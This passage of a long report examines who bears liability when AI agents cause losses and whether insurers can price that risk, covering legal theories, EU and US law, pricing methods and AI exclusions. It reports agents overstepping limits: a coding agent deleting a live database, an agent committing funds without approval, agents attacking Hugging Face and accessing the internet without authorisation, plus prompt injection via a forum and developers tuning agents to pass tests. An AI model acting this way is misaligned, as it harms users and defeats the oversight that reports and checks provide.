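- If the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. The person who hires a contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's methods, so blame shifts toward the company that gave the agent its powers.
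- If a person acts on the AI's advice, as a lawyer does when filing a brief that a chatbot helped to write, blame depends on whether the system disclosed its uncertainty and whether the person checked.
- If the agent substitutes a goal of its own, the user is not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

One of Yao's cases closely resembles the furniture maker's. A man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, and he ended up spending nearly €4,000 to attend. If he is the principal, as Ayres and Balkin's view suggests, he would be the first person the organizers could pursue. Under Yao's approach, the developer or deployer might have to pay if the product had no spending cap and did not ask for confirmation.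 The man's share would rise if he had knowingly authorized the agent to sign contracts.

Under Yao's test, the PocketOS agent probably did not substitute its own goal, because it deleted the volume as a step toward finishing its task. Anysphere would bear much of the blame if Cursor allowed an irreversible deletion without asking for approval. PocketOS would bear more if it had knowingly turned off such checks.

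One weakness of the contractor comparison is that a victim can sue a human contractor, who may have assets or insurance, but can't sue an AI agent. If the agent's user isn't liable either, the victim can recover only from the developer, which may be unable to pay. Yao's strict liability for agents that change their goals also goes further than Calo expects courts to go.

Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts decide who is responsible case by case, using their framework of operational agency. A court would examine three observable traits of the AI system as evidence of human fault. How strongly the system pursues goals is a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences is a proxy for foresight, and its safety features are a proxy for the standard of care. A causal graph would then connect the system to its developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users, and the court would divide the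 blame among them.

This could spread the PocketOS loss across several companies, because the graph would include Anysphere's guardrails, PocketOS's storage of the token and Railway's instant deletion. In the Hugging Face case, one agent's recorded reasoning described the attack as "arguably unauthorized", but that does not prove that anyone at OpenAI expected it. The sighting of unauthorized internet access in May is better evidence of foresight, because it concerns what people knew.

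The choice among these approaches affects who would need insurance. If deployers are liable for their agents, a requirement that covers only developers would leave most victims' claims uninsured. If Yao is right, developers need most of the cover. One way to combine the two would be to let victims claim from the deployer, which could then recover from the developer, much as a British motor insurer pays the victim first and then pursues the manufacturer, though liability caps would often block the deployer's recovery.

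### Proving what happened

All of these approaches depend on facts that may be hard to establish. An agent's action results from the user's instructions, the developer's standing instructions, the model's behavior and the tools the agent can use. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, while Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions. Crane wrote that Railway offered no tokens with narrower access. Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, that narrower tokens existed, but acknowledged that customers could easily miss them.

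Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. This is weak evidence because a language model's explanation of an earlier action is new text, which may not reflect what caused the action. The commands the agent sent, the permissions it held and any approvals it requested are more reliable evidence.

A hostile outsider may also have influenced the agent. Li describes Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post messages for one another. Researchers found that an exposed database key let anyone change the posts, so an attacker could have slipped instructions to thousands of agents. If the furniture maker's agent canceled the hinge contract after reading such a post, the person most at fault would be an attacker whom nobody could identify. The supplier would then have to show that the furniture maker or the developer should have protected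 the agent against such attacks.

The likely defendant often has the best records of the incident. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from its own systems and still could not tell whose model had attacked it. It found out because OpenAI investigated and came forward. A small company with fewer records might never discover whom to sue if the model's owner were less forthcoming.

Records can also disappear without any bad faith. When OpenAI rebuilt an internal server in early July, it cleared messages that its agents had left there for one another, although it could still date the first one to May 12. Yao proposes that courts draw conclusions against a company that controlled the logging system and cannot produce adequate logs, which would give companies a reason to keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed. Lior argues more generally that courts do not always need to see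 inside the system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that wipes a live database during a routine test, though it would not show which of three companies was at fault.

### The European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market from December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the harm, the court may presume the defect, the link, or both. Manufacturers cannot use contract terms to exclude this liability.

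These rules remove several of the obstacles that US claimants face, but only for individuals. People can claim for death, injury, damage to property and lost or corrupted data. The directive excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. Someone whose agent erased years of family photographs could claim the cost of recovering them. PocketOS, Hugging Face and the hinge supplier could not use the directive because they are companies. The supplier's loss is also purely financial, which the directive does not cover.

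The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have helped businesses more, because it would have let courts presume a causal link between a company's breach of duty and what its AI system did. Without it, businesses that suffer losses have to rely on contracts and national laws, which differ. For example, German negligence law generally does not protect against purely financial loss, while French law has no general bar on such claims.

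### The US administration's position

The US administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks consider existing law more effective. President Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, a new federal AI task force said companies must report incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm".

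That statement goes further than existing law, but it does not give victims a new right to sue, override liability caps or change the rule on purely financial losses, which is mostly a matter of state law. Eastland found few precedents on who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful their developers must be. Until courts set more precedents, insurers that cover agent developers have to estimate both how often agents will fail and how often judges will make developers pay.

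## Can insurers price the losses that AI agents cause?

An insurer builds a premium from three parts:

premium = expected frequency × expected severity + charge for uncertainty and capital + expenses

An insurer's expected losses are the number of claims it expects in a year (expected frequency) multiplied by the average cost of a claim (expected severity). The furniture maker's $3,000 premium was $2,000 for expected losses, from one $60,000 claim every thirty years, plus a $1,000 loading. If $400 of the loading pays for selling the policy and handling claims, the remaining $600 pays for the capital the insurer holds in case claims are worse than expected. The simulated insurer in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) also prices cover for AI losses by adding expected losses, expenses and the cost of capital.

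Insurers know their own expenses fairly well, but they can't yet reliably estimate how often AI agents will cause claims or how much those claims will cost. They therefore have to charge more to cover the uncertainty.

### Too few claims, and they soon go out of date

Suppose a firm averages one claim every thirty years, but its insurer doesn't know that rate. To see about 100 claims, the insurer would have to cover 1,000 similar firms for three years. Chance alone would still typically make its estimate about 10% too high or too low. That would be accurate enough if agents stayed the same, but Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, it would double nine times in three years, and by then few people would still use the agents that caused the first year's claims.

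Many losses also go unrecorded. An agent's failure can be harder to notice than a car crash, because its wrong results may look plausible. If the furniture maker's agent pays 4% too much for every order of varnish, nobody may notice for a year. Companies often settle lawsuits privately, and public databases of AI incidents rarely give the cost in dollars.

Fast development may help insurers find out sooner whether a safeguard works. Trout and colleagues estimate that a cycle of development, use and learning takes about eight months for agents and ten years for cars. The shorter cycle helps more with first-party claims, which usually arrive soon after the loss, than with lawsuits that take years.

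Attackers make the frequency of losses even less stable because, unlike hail, they adapt to defenses. If the furniture maker's agent ignores instructions in emails, an attacker can hide them in a supplier's price list instead. New tools can also change the frequency suddenly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. No insurer had claims data from attacks by such a model.

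### What could an insurer count instead of miles?

Insurers have no agreed unit of exposure for AI agents, which is the quantity an insurer uses to scale the premium. Motor insurers use the mile, so when a fleet doubles its mileage, the insurer can double its estimate of the fleet's losses.

Insurers often use a company's revenue or number of employees as a rough substitute for how much it uses AI agents. Two furniture makers with equal revenue would then pay the same, even if one uses its agent to summarize catalogs and the other lets it buy all its timber. Trout and colleagues would prefer to measure use directly, by counting requests to the AI model or the tokens (small pieces of text) it reads and writes. They suggest that model providers could supply these figures automatically, much as a device in a truck reports how far it has driven.

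Token counts are a poor guide to possible losses, however. The agent might process two million tokens comparing oak prices and buy nothing, then use a few hundred to cancel the hinge contract. Trout and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that some models use far more tokens for slightly better answers, and that token counts differ between providers.

A count of consequential actions would track the risk more closely. For a purchasing agent, an insurer could count orders and cancellations, or add up the money the agent commits. For a coding agent, it might count commands that change or delete data. But an insurer couldn't combine these counts into one rate, because a thousand timber orders and a thousand database commands don't carry the same risk. It would need separate claims records for each kind of agent, which would make the shortage of data worse.

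Once an insurer has chosen a unit, it can adjust the premium if use changes. Weil points out that insurers base workers' compensation premiums on an employer's estimated payroll, then correct them at the end of the year to match the actual payroll. If the furniture maker expected its agent to place 2,000 orders and the agent placed 20,000, the insurer could charge for the other 18,000. Without that charge, it would have collected a tenth of the premium it needed. Such jumps may be common, since customers of Trout's company tend to use AI much more once they move from a trial to everyday operations.

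### One large claim can change the average

Severity, the average size of a claim, is hard to estimate when a few claims are much larger than the rest. Suppose an insurer that covers agent developers has paid 99 claims of $60,000 each. Then a faulty update cancels contracts at 500 furniture makers and produces a claim of $30 million. The average rises from $60,000 to $359,400. Premiums based on the first 99 claims would have been about a sixth of what the insurer needed.

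Trout and colleagues think the largest losses from AI are growing. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, which cost the airline little. In 2025 a solar company in Minnesota sued Google, alleging that false statements in AI search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. But both cases concern false information rather than actions, so they are weak evidence about agents that place orders or delete data.

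### The nine criteria of insurability

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Berliner published in 1982. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report for the Geneva Association (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), applies these criteria to generative AI, which includes the language models that agents run on. The association's members are the chief executives of insurance and reinsurance companies.

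| Criterion | What an insurer wants | Main concern about generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance at a predictable rate | Failures may be systematic if nobody validates the output |
| Maximum possible loss | A loss the insurer can bear | Faulty or malicious code could disrupt services on a large scale |
| Average loss | A moderate cost per incident | Misinformation and regulatory fines can be expensive |
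| Frequency | Enough losses, from similar risks, to estimate a rate | Records are few and uses vary widely |
| Information asymmetry | Customers who know little that the insurer doesn't | Insurers struggle to check systems and safeguards |
| Premiums | A price that covers costs and that customers can afford | The charge for uncertainty may be too high for small firms |
| Coverage limits | Limits high enough for customers to accept | Insurers may offer only low ones |
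| Public policy | Cover that is consistent with social values | Cover might extend to harmful or biased content |
| Legality | Cover that complies with clear laws | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

The first five criteria are actuarial, the next two concern the market and the last two concern society. The most serious concerns that Jia and colleagues raised are all actuarial. The Geneva Association (2025) singles out maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry in its summary.

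Some later accounts differ. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists frequency instead of average loss among the three failures, and counts five other criteria under strain in one place and six in another. The substitution matters because Jia and colleagues expect that, in the medium term, losses will become frequent enough to estimate. More claims would improve insurers' estimates of frequency but wouldn't reduce the average loss.

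Jia and colleagues stress that their results are a matter of judgment. The results also apply to generative AI as a whole, but a narrow agent may do much better. If the furniture maker's agent can't spend more than $25,000 on an order or cancel a contract, the maximum and average losses are both modest. Worries about copyright and misinformation hardly apply to such an agent.

Information asymmetry is harder to remove. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine, who contributed to the report, notes that insurers can often judge cyber risks from public data, but AI mostly runs inside individual companies. The insurer would have to take the furniture maker's word for the $25,000 limit or ask for access to the agent's settings.

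Jia and colleagues also surveyed 600 people involved in buying business insurance in six countries. The firms that used generative AI most, or had suffered severe failures with it, wanted cover most, which they treat as a sign of possible adverse selection. But an insurer that knew how much each firm used AI could charge heavy users more, so the result is partly another reason to find a good unit of exposure.

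More than two thirds of respondents would pay at least 10% more for cover that included these risks, but fewer than 40% of the smallest firms would. If the furniture maker spends $20,000 a year on all its insurance, an extra 10% is $2,000. That would pay for its expected loss but not the $1,000 loading.

### Test scores in place of past claims

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues, proposes pricing agents from tests until insurers have enough claims. Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents and would benefit if other insurers and customers accepted this approach. The report's formula is:

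premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. Suppose the furniture maker's agent places 2,000 orders a year, each with a 1-in-60,000 chance of leading to a $60,000 claim. The expected loss is again $2,000. The insurer multiplies this by 0.8 because an employee approves large orders, by 1 because furniture is an average sector, and by 1.2 for accumulation risk. With a 10% profit margin, the premium is $2,133. These multipliers are invented because the report doesn't propose any. The formula also has no separate term for expenses, so an insurer would have to add one.

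Two kinds of test would give insurers the numbers they lack. In a performance evaluation, testers run the agent on realistic tasks and count how often it fails, to estimate the probability of failure. In red teaming, they try to make it fail as badly as possible, which helps estimate the largest loss. Both test the agent the customer uses now, whereas data on past claims come from older agents and combine good ones with bad ones.

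Rare failures are hard to measure this way. Suppose testers run the agent through 10,000 simulated orders and see no serious mistake. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the expected loss on 2,000 orders a year would be $36,000, which is 18 times the true figure. Testers would need about 180,000 orders without a failure to rule out a rate above 1 in 60,000. Automated tests on that scale may be affordable, but they are useful only if the simulated orders include the ambiguous emails and unusual requests that cause mistakes in practice.

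A developer also has a reason to tune its agent to any test where a good score lowers its premium. An insurer could change the tests often, but scores from different years would then be harder to compare.

System features are easier to check. An insurer would ask whether the agent carries out actions or only recommends them, how much a person supervises it, and whether it works with other agents. The insurer might also look for a safeguard called the "rule of two", which allows an agent to do at most two of three things: read material from untrusted sources, see private data, and send messages outside the company or make important changes inside it. An attacker who plants an instruction in a supplier's price list then can't use the agent to both find confidential records and send them out.

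Trout and colleagues compare this to fire insurance. The Insurance Services Office, which rates risks for US insurers, scores each community's fire protection from 0 to 105.5, and property insurers charge less where the score is high. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. Fire insurers can compare community scores with more than a century of fires, but insurers of AI agents have no similar record, so they can't tell whether requiring approval for large orders cuts claims by 20% or by 80%.

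### Are incidents growing more slowly than use?

The same report tries to build an equivalent of road deaths per mile for the most advanced AI systems. Trout's company compiled an index of incidents and an index of usage for 2023 to 2025. It set each data series to 1 in its first year, normally 2023, and then averaged the series.

The incident index combines reports in a public database of AI incidents, content reports and removals at OpenAI, account bans and child-safety reports at Anthropic, and lawsuits. The usage index combines the numbers of ChatGPT and Google Gemini users, daily messages to ChatGPT, tokens processed, and business spending on AI models, which gets double weight.

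By 2025 the incident index had reached about 3.8 and the usage index about 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. With any one data series removed, the fall was between 69% and 89%. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two series.

The fall is a useful sign that the technology or its users are improving, but insurers can't use it as the frequency in the premium formula. Both indices start at 1, so they show how fast incidents and use grew, not how many incidents occur per thousand orders. The incident index also mixes real harms with misuse that companies blocked, and it doesn't measure what each incident cost. Much of the data comes from consumer chatbots. Trout and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call the data too noisy for strong conclusions.

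A narrower comparison in the report shows much less improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's content reports and removals grew 5.1 times while daily messages grew 5.8 times, so the ratio of reports and removals to messages fell by only about 12%. Better detection may have raised the number of reports, in which case the actual improvement was larger.

An insurer's costs also depend on the total number of incidents. If use grows 19-fold and incidents per use fall by 80%, the number of incidents still almost quadruples. An insurer that charged each company a fixed premium could lose money even as agents became more reliable.

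### From an agent's actions to a premium

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose pricing from an agent's trace, the record of the tools it used and the messages it sent during a task. They call the method trace-economic underwriting. It works as follows:

1. The insurer defines the agent's role, such as reordering materials, and limits its permissions so that different runs are comparable.
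2. A program sorts each action in the trace into a type, such as reading, writing, sending a message, making a payment or deleting.
3. It scores each action for irreversibility, how much the action could affect, uncertainty, how late it comes in the task, and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. It multiplies irreversibility by a weighted sum of the other four, so an action that only reads data scores zero.
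4. It combines the average score with the average of the worst scores to get a risk score for the whole trace.
5. A formula with two adjustable numbers, fitted to past runs, turns the risk score into a probability of a claim, p.
6. The insurer estimates the severity of the loss, S, from the task and the customer's assets. With a deductible D, a limit C, a share ρ that the customer keeps, and a discount v for doubt about what caused the loss, the expected loss is p × v × (1 − ρ) × the average of min(max(S − D, 0), C).
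7. The premium is (1 + θ) × the expected loss + λ × the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The insurer chooses θ and λ.

Suppose the furniture maker's agent is about to cancel the $60,000 hinge contract, and the insurer estimates from its trace that there is a 2% chance of a claim. The deductible is $5,000, the limit is $50,000, the customer keeps 10% of the loss, and v is 0.8. The insurer expects to pay $36,000 if there is a claim, so the expected loss is $720. Among the worst 5% of cases, two in five would involve a claim, so the average loss in those cases is $14,400. With θ at 20% and λ at 0.3, the premium is $864 (1.2 × $720) plus $4,320 (0.3 × $14,400), or $5,184.

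Most of that premium pays for the risk of a bad outcome, and having an employee check the cancellation would be much cheaper. The method therefore also includes a review whenever the review would cost less than it is expected to save in claims. The insurer would set premiums from completed traces, since a new task has no trace yet, and use the current trace only to decide when to intervene.

Xu and colleagues had no insurance claims from AI agents to test this on. Their evidence combines real and invented data:

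| Part of the test | Source | Real or simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Main set of agent runs | 25,000 generated cases | Simulated |
| Second set of agent runs | 1,000 traces from coding agents | Real |
| Customers and their assets | Four profiles, such as financial operations and customer support | Simulated |
| Cost of losses | Rules that use 31 public cases as a guide | Estimated |

In the main simulation, charging every customer of a product the same price produced an average error of $17,700 per case. Basing the price on the trace and the customer's circumstances cut the error to $569. With a single price, low-risk customers paid $17,000 to $20,000 too much per case, while some financial customers paid up to $55,000 too little. The low-risk customers then left, which raised the price for everyone else.

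The $569 figure is weaker evidence than it seems because the "correct" losses came from the researchers' own rules, which use the same traces and customer profiles as the price. If those rules are right, the result shows that a single price is unfair, but it doesn't test the rules themselves. Experts accepted 295 of 300 loss labels without changes, so the rules seem reasonable, though Xu and colleagues say this doesn't confirm the dollar amounts.

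The risk score did less well when tested against real outcomes. On 5,000 coding traces, it ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A more complex model reached 68% but was harder to explain to a customer or a claims adjuster. A failed coding task also often costs nobody anything, so predicting failures well is not the same as predicting claims.

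The reviews were more promising. On the 1,000 real traces, they cut the average estimated loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. They covered 18.8% of tasks, while a panel of AI models that gave similar protection reviewed 51.3%.

Better information alone didn't keep the simulated insurer solvent. Without a charge for extreme losses, its premiums covered claims and administration less than 5% of the time. With the largest charge tested, they covered them about 80% of the time, but fewer customers bought cover. Xu and colleagues also conclude that their method can't price a general-purpose agent, because the insurer would never collect enough comparable runs. A law requiring cover for every agent would therefore include many agents that this method can't price.

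### Does an insurer need to know the true risk?

Weil argues that a lack of loss data doesn't prevent insurers from pricing the risk. They need only a price at which they are willing to sell coverage, and they can set it high when they have little evidence. Weil notes that insurers covered satellite launches before satellites had a loss record, and that in 1957 they formed pools to insure nuclear reactors when none had melted down.

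The nuclear example is the stronger of the two. Insurers had little data, but they had money at stake and made a better estimate than the government. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of a reactor's operation, which a later study found was roughly right. A government report from the same period estimated one per 20,000 years. For a country with 100 reactors, the insurers' figure means a serious incident every four years, and the government's means one every 200 years.

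But nuclear insurers had few reactors to inspect, and the designs changed slowly. Agents are much more numerous and change faster. The 1957 law also limited the industry's liability and had the government cover losses above the private insurance, although an ordinary policy limit also caps what an insurer can lose on each agent. Weil gives no premiums or results for satellites, so that example shows only that insurers were willing to sell the cover. A satellite has a known value and its owner soon learns whether the launch failed, so it is simpler to insure than liability for an agent's mistakes.

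Weil is probably right that insurers can find a price, but careful customers may not want to pay it. Suppose an insurer thinks the furniture maker's agent could cause a $60,000 claim as often as once in ten years or as rarely as once in a hundred. The expected loss is then between $600 and $6,000 a year. A cautious insurer charges $7,000, which is the top of that range plus its $1,000 loading. A furniture maker that supervises its agent closely, and expects one claim in a century, won't buy that policy unless the law forces it to.

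A cautious price may also do little for safety, because a developer has no reason to buy a safeguard if the insurer charges the same high price with or without it. Weil expects discounts for systems that are easier to evaluate. These would reward developers for being open, but they would encourage care only if the evaluations predict claims.

Insurers can also set prices too low. Trout notes that critics have documented insurers underpricing risks to win market share. Such an insurer eventually has to pay the claims, but they can take years to arrive. In the meantime, its low prices may force more cautious competitors to lower theirs.

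### The record of cyber insurance

Weil also cites cyber insurance, which is the closest precedent because it too involves fast-changing software and attackers who adapt. Insurers started selling it before they had much data. According to Jia and colleagues, the first policies, in the late 1990s, offered narrow cover and very low limits. CSIS estimates that the market took roughly 20 years to mature, and even then insurers lacked a good system for verifying customers' security.

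For years, cyber insurers relied mainly on annual questionnaires. These soon went out of date, and customers often answered them wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. Insurers also kept their claims data to themselves, hoping to price better than their competitors. It took until 2021 for several major insurers to set up CyberAcuView, a company to pool this data.

By then prices had proved too low. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, surged in 2020 and 2021. Premiums rose abruptly, and many companies that wanted cover could no longer afford it. Insurers still pass about half of their cyber premiums to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, according to Trout and colleagues. That suggests many insurers are reluctant to keep the risk at the prices they charge.

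Among the 20 largest US cyber insurers in 2020, the share of premiums spent on claims was 74 percentage points lower in the best-performing quartile than in the worst. Trout and colleagues see this gap as evidence that insurers can reduce claims by selecting customers carefully and helping them with security. Corvus and Beazley, two specialists that offer such help, report results similar to those of the best quartile. But the comparison sorts insurers by their results, so the best quartile will always include some that were lucky. Following the same insurers from year to year would make the comparison more convincing.

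Cyber insurers have since improved their methods. Many now scan customers' systems from outside throughout the year, and cloud computing companies give them data on customers' security settings. If model providers agreed to share similar data, insurers of AI agents could copy these methods and save themselves some of the 20 years.

When cyber premiums jumped, a company could buy less cover or none. If premiums for AI agents jumped, a developer with a legal duty to insure would have to pay the higher premium, qualify for a bond or self-insurance, or withdraw its agent.

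## Can companies buy the cover that a law would demand?

At the end of 2026, a company can buy up to about $50 million of insurance written specifically for AI agents, but only from a few specialist sellers. Ordinary business policies have covered many AI losses by default, but insurers have started to remove that cover.

### What older policies still cover

According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover that nobody has priced. Silent cover extends no further than the policy that contains it, and *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) describes large gaps in what these policies cover. General liability insurance, which businesses buy against claims for injury and property damage, often excludes software and technical services. Errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes, may pay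 for faulty software but not for injuries. Cyber insurance usually covers data breaches but not an agent's decisions.

Suppose the furniture maker's agent orders bolts that are too weak, and a chair collapses under a customer, who wins $200,000. An older general liability policy would probably cover the $200,000 but not the hinge supplier's $60,000, which involves neither injury nor property damage.

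Small differences in wording can decide a claim. CSIS reports that roughly 700 corporate security chiefs gave input to a review of the summer's AI hacking incidents, which advised them to check how their insurance policies define "user". If the word means only an employee or contractor, the insurer may owe nothing for what an agent does.

A financial security requirement would force insurers to decide in advance whether a policy covers an AI agent, because they would have to certify that it does. California requires this kind of certification for self-driving test cars.

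### What the exclusions remove

Most US general liability policies build on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO). In January 2026, ISO introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives a description of three forms from ISO's parent company, Verisk:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
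- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a company's products and finished work.

ISO defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text and code (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). An agent that runs on a language model fits that definition even if its job is to order bolts rather than write text or code.

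The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) explains that a contractor who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that project. The furniture maker's insurer could likewise refuse to pay for the collapsed chair because an agent chose the bolts, even though a person fitted them. Lyons expects disputes over how broadly the wording applies.

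These forms make little difference to the hinge supplier, because a general liability policy would not have covered its loss anyway. Exclusions in errors and omissions policies matter more for financial losses. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for these and some other policies. It bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover just because a claimant alleges that AI played a part. If an outside service ran the purchasing agent, that service's errors and omissions policy might have paid for the furniture maker's useless veneer, but Berkley's exclusion would rule that out.

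CSIS reports that ISO confirmed in July 2026 it was also drafting exclusions for agentic AI. Cyber insurance has changed less. In *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, the law firm Fenwick calls it the most stable source of AI cover for now and says some insurers have added wording to confirm that they will pay for attacks carried out with AI.

### How many insurers have filed exclusions?

More than 60 US property and liability insurers filed AI exclusions with state regulators in 2026, according to CSIS. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among them, and cites a report in The Information that regulators approved more than 80% of the requests.

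*Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the Big "I", a trade association for insurance agents, reports a lower approval rate. Of the generative AI exclusions filed from January 1 to April 21, regulators had approved just over 41% and rejected fewer than 1%. The rest were presumably still pending, which would mean regulators had approved nearly all the exclusions they had ruled on. Reasons for rejection included overly broad wording, missing definitions and conflicts with new state AI laws.

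Rosanes reports that by July 31 the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage had found 4,078 filing records, 2,369 of them in force, in 49 states and the District of Columbia. These are state-level records, so one insurer's form can appear many times. In the Big "I" data, seven insurers made more than 60% of the filings.

None of these figures shows how many policies contain an exclusion. An insurer may file a form so that it can use it later, and AIG, which has filed one, says it has no current plans to use it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Jergler, expects insurers to adopt exclusions quickly but thinks some will keep covering AI to win customers. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's view that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Her company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risks, so it would benefit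 if more of them offered cover.

CSIS also reproduces a Geneva Association table that compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This count overstates the gap, because a company needs only one of its policies to cover a loss, and some policies were never meant to cover certain losses. Employment insurance, for example, was never meant to cover damaged property.

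### Policies that name AI

Five sellers show what affirmative cover is available. "Not given" in the table means that CSIS describes the product without stating a limit.

| Seller | Who can buy it | What it covers | Highest limit | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | AI vendors and their customers | Liability when an agent fails | $50 million | An audit, which affects price and availability |
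| Armilla | Companies that build or deploy AI | Other people's losses from AI errors and agent mistakes | $25 million in total; $5 million per model | A technical review of each system |
| Munich Re (aiSure) | Companies with a defined AI system | Performance below an agreed level | Not given | Agreement on how to measure performance |
| CFC | Buyers of seven existing product lines | AI losses named in those policies | Not given | Terms of the underlying policy |
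| Testudo | Medium-sized and large companies that use generative AI | Lawsuits over generative AI | Reportedly $9.25 million | The claim must arrive during the policy period |

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, tests agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and offers better terms for safer ones, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025). CSIS puts AIUC's coverage limit at $50 million and names the voice-AI company ElevenLabs as a customer.

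Armilla sells policies on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* lists cover for agents' incorrect decisions, leaks of private data, damage to other people's property and the cost of defending regulatory investigations. When it announced the $25 million limit, Armilla (2026) said its policy pays before a customer's traditional insurance and each policy includes an independent certification of the AI system.

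One of Armilla's examples is close to the furniture maker's case. A procurement firm's agent falls below an agreed level of accuracy and sends clients' orders to the wrong suppliers, and the policy pays the clients' claims. If the same condition applied to the furniture maker, one wrong cancellation among 2,000 correct orders might not lower the agent's accuracy enough to trigger cover. The policy wouldn't cover the veneer in any case, because the agent cover is for other people's claims.

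Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018. The policy pays when an AI system's error rate or accuracy misses an agreed target, which avoids arguments about fault. It works better for a tool that makes the same decision repeatedly, such as the mortgage-screening system Munich Re insures, than for an agent with many different tasks. According to InsureYourAgent, an anonymous website, Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched AI liability cover for smaller companies in March 2026.

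CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026, so its customers do not need a separate AI policy. Testudo launched in January 2026 with backing from Lloyd's, and Ross (2026) reports that it also helps customers find and reduce their AI risks. The figure for Testudo's limit comes from AgentInsured, another anonymous site, and is less certain than the others. Testudo's policy is "claims-made", meaning it pays only if the claim arrives while the policy is in force. Someone who sued two years after an agent's mistake might find that the policy had lapsed. California's bond for self-driving cars, by contrast, still covers events that happened before the bond was cancelled.

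A limit of $25 million or $50 million would be enough for many agent developers. The $30 million loss that the faulty update caused 500 suppliers would exceed Armilla's total limit of $25 million but not AIUC's limit of $50 million. Armilla's $5 million per-model limit is more restrictive, since a developer with a single agent would need a second insurer's policy to meet a $10 million requirement.

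Few companies seem to have bought any of these products. Fenwick says affirmative cover is in its early stages and not yet widely adopted, and CSIS calls the products "boutique". Neither gives the number of policies or the premiums collected.

Contractors who are losing cover have even less choice. Rosanes reports that no "admitted" product, meaning one from a state-licensed insurer, replaces it. If a law accepted only admitted insurers, these contractors could not use insurance to comply. California avoids this problem for self-driving cars by also accepting surplus lines insurers.

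### What OpenAI's cover implies for the largest companies

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide frontier models. Insurers fear that one provider's mistake could cause 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

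If a law required $1 billion of security, OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover would count towards it, and the company would have to prove by other means that it could pay the remaining $700 million. Trout considered roughly $20 billion the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, and OpenAI's reported cover is 1.5% of that.

The figure is more than a year old and came from unnamed sources. It also shows only what OpenAI bought at the prices available then, and a company under a legal duty might pay more. But Kalinich's remark suggests that money was not the only constraint. If a law had required billions in cover and accepted only insurance as proof, OpenAI probably could not have complied.

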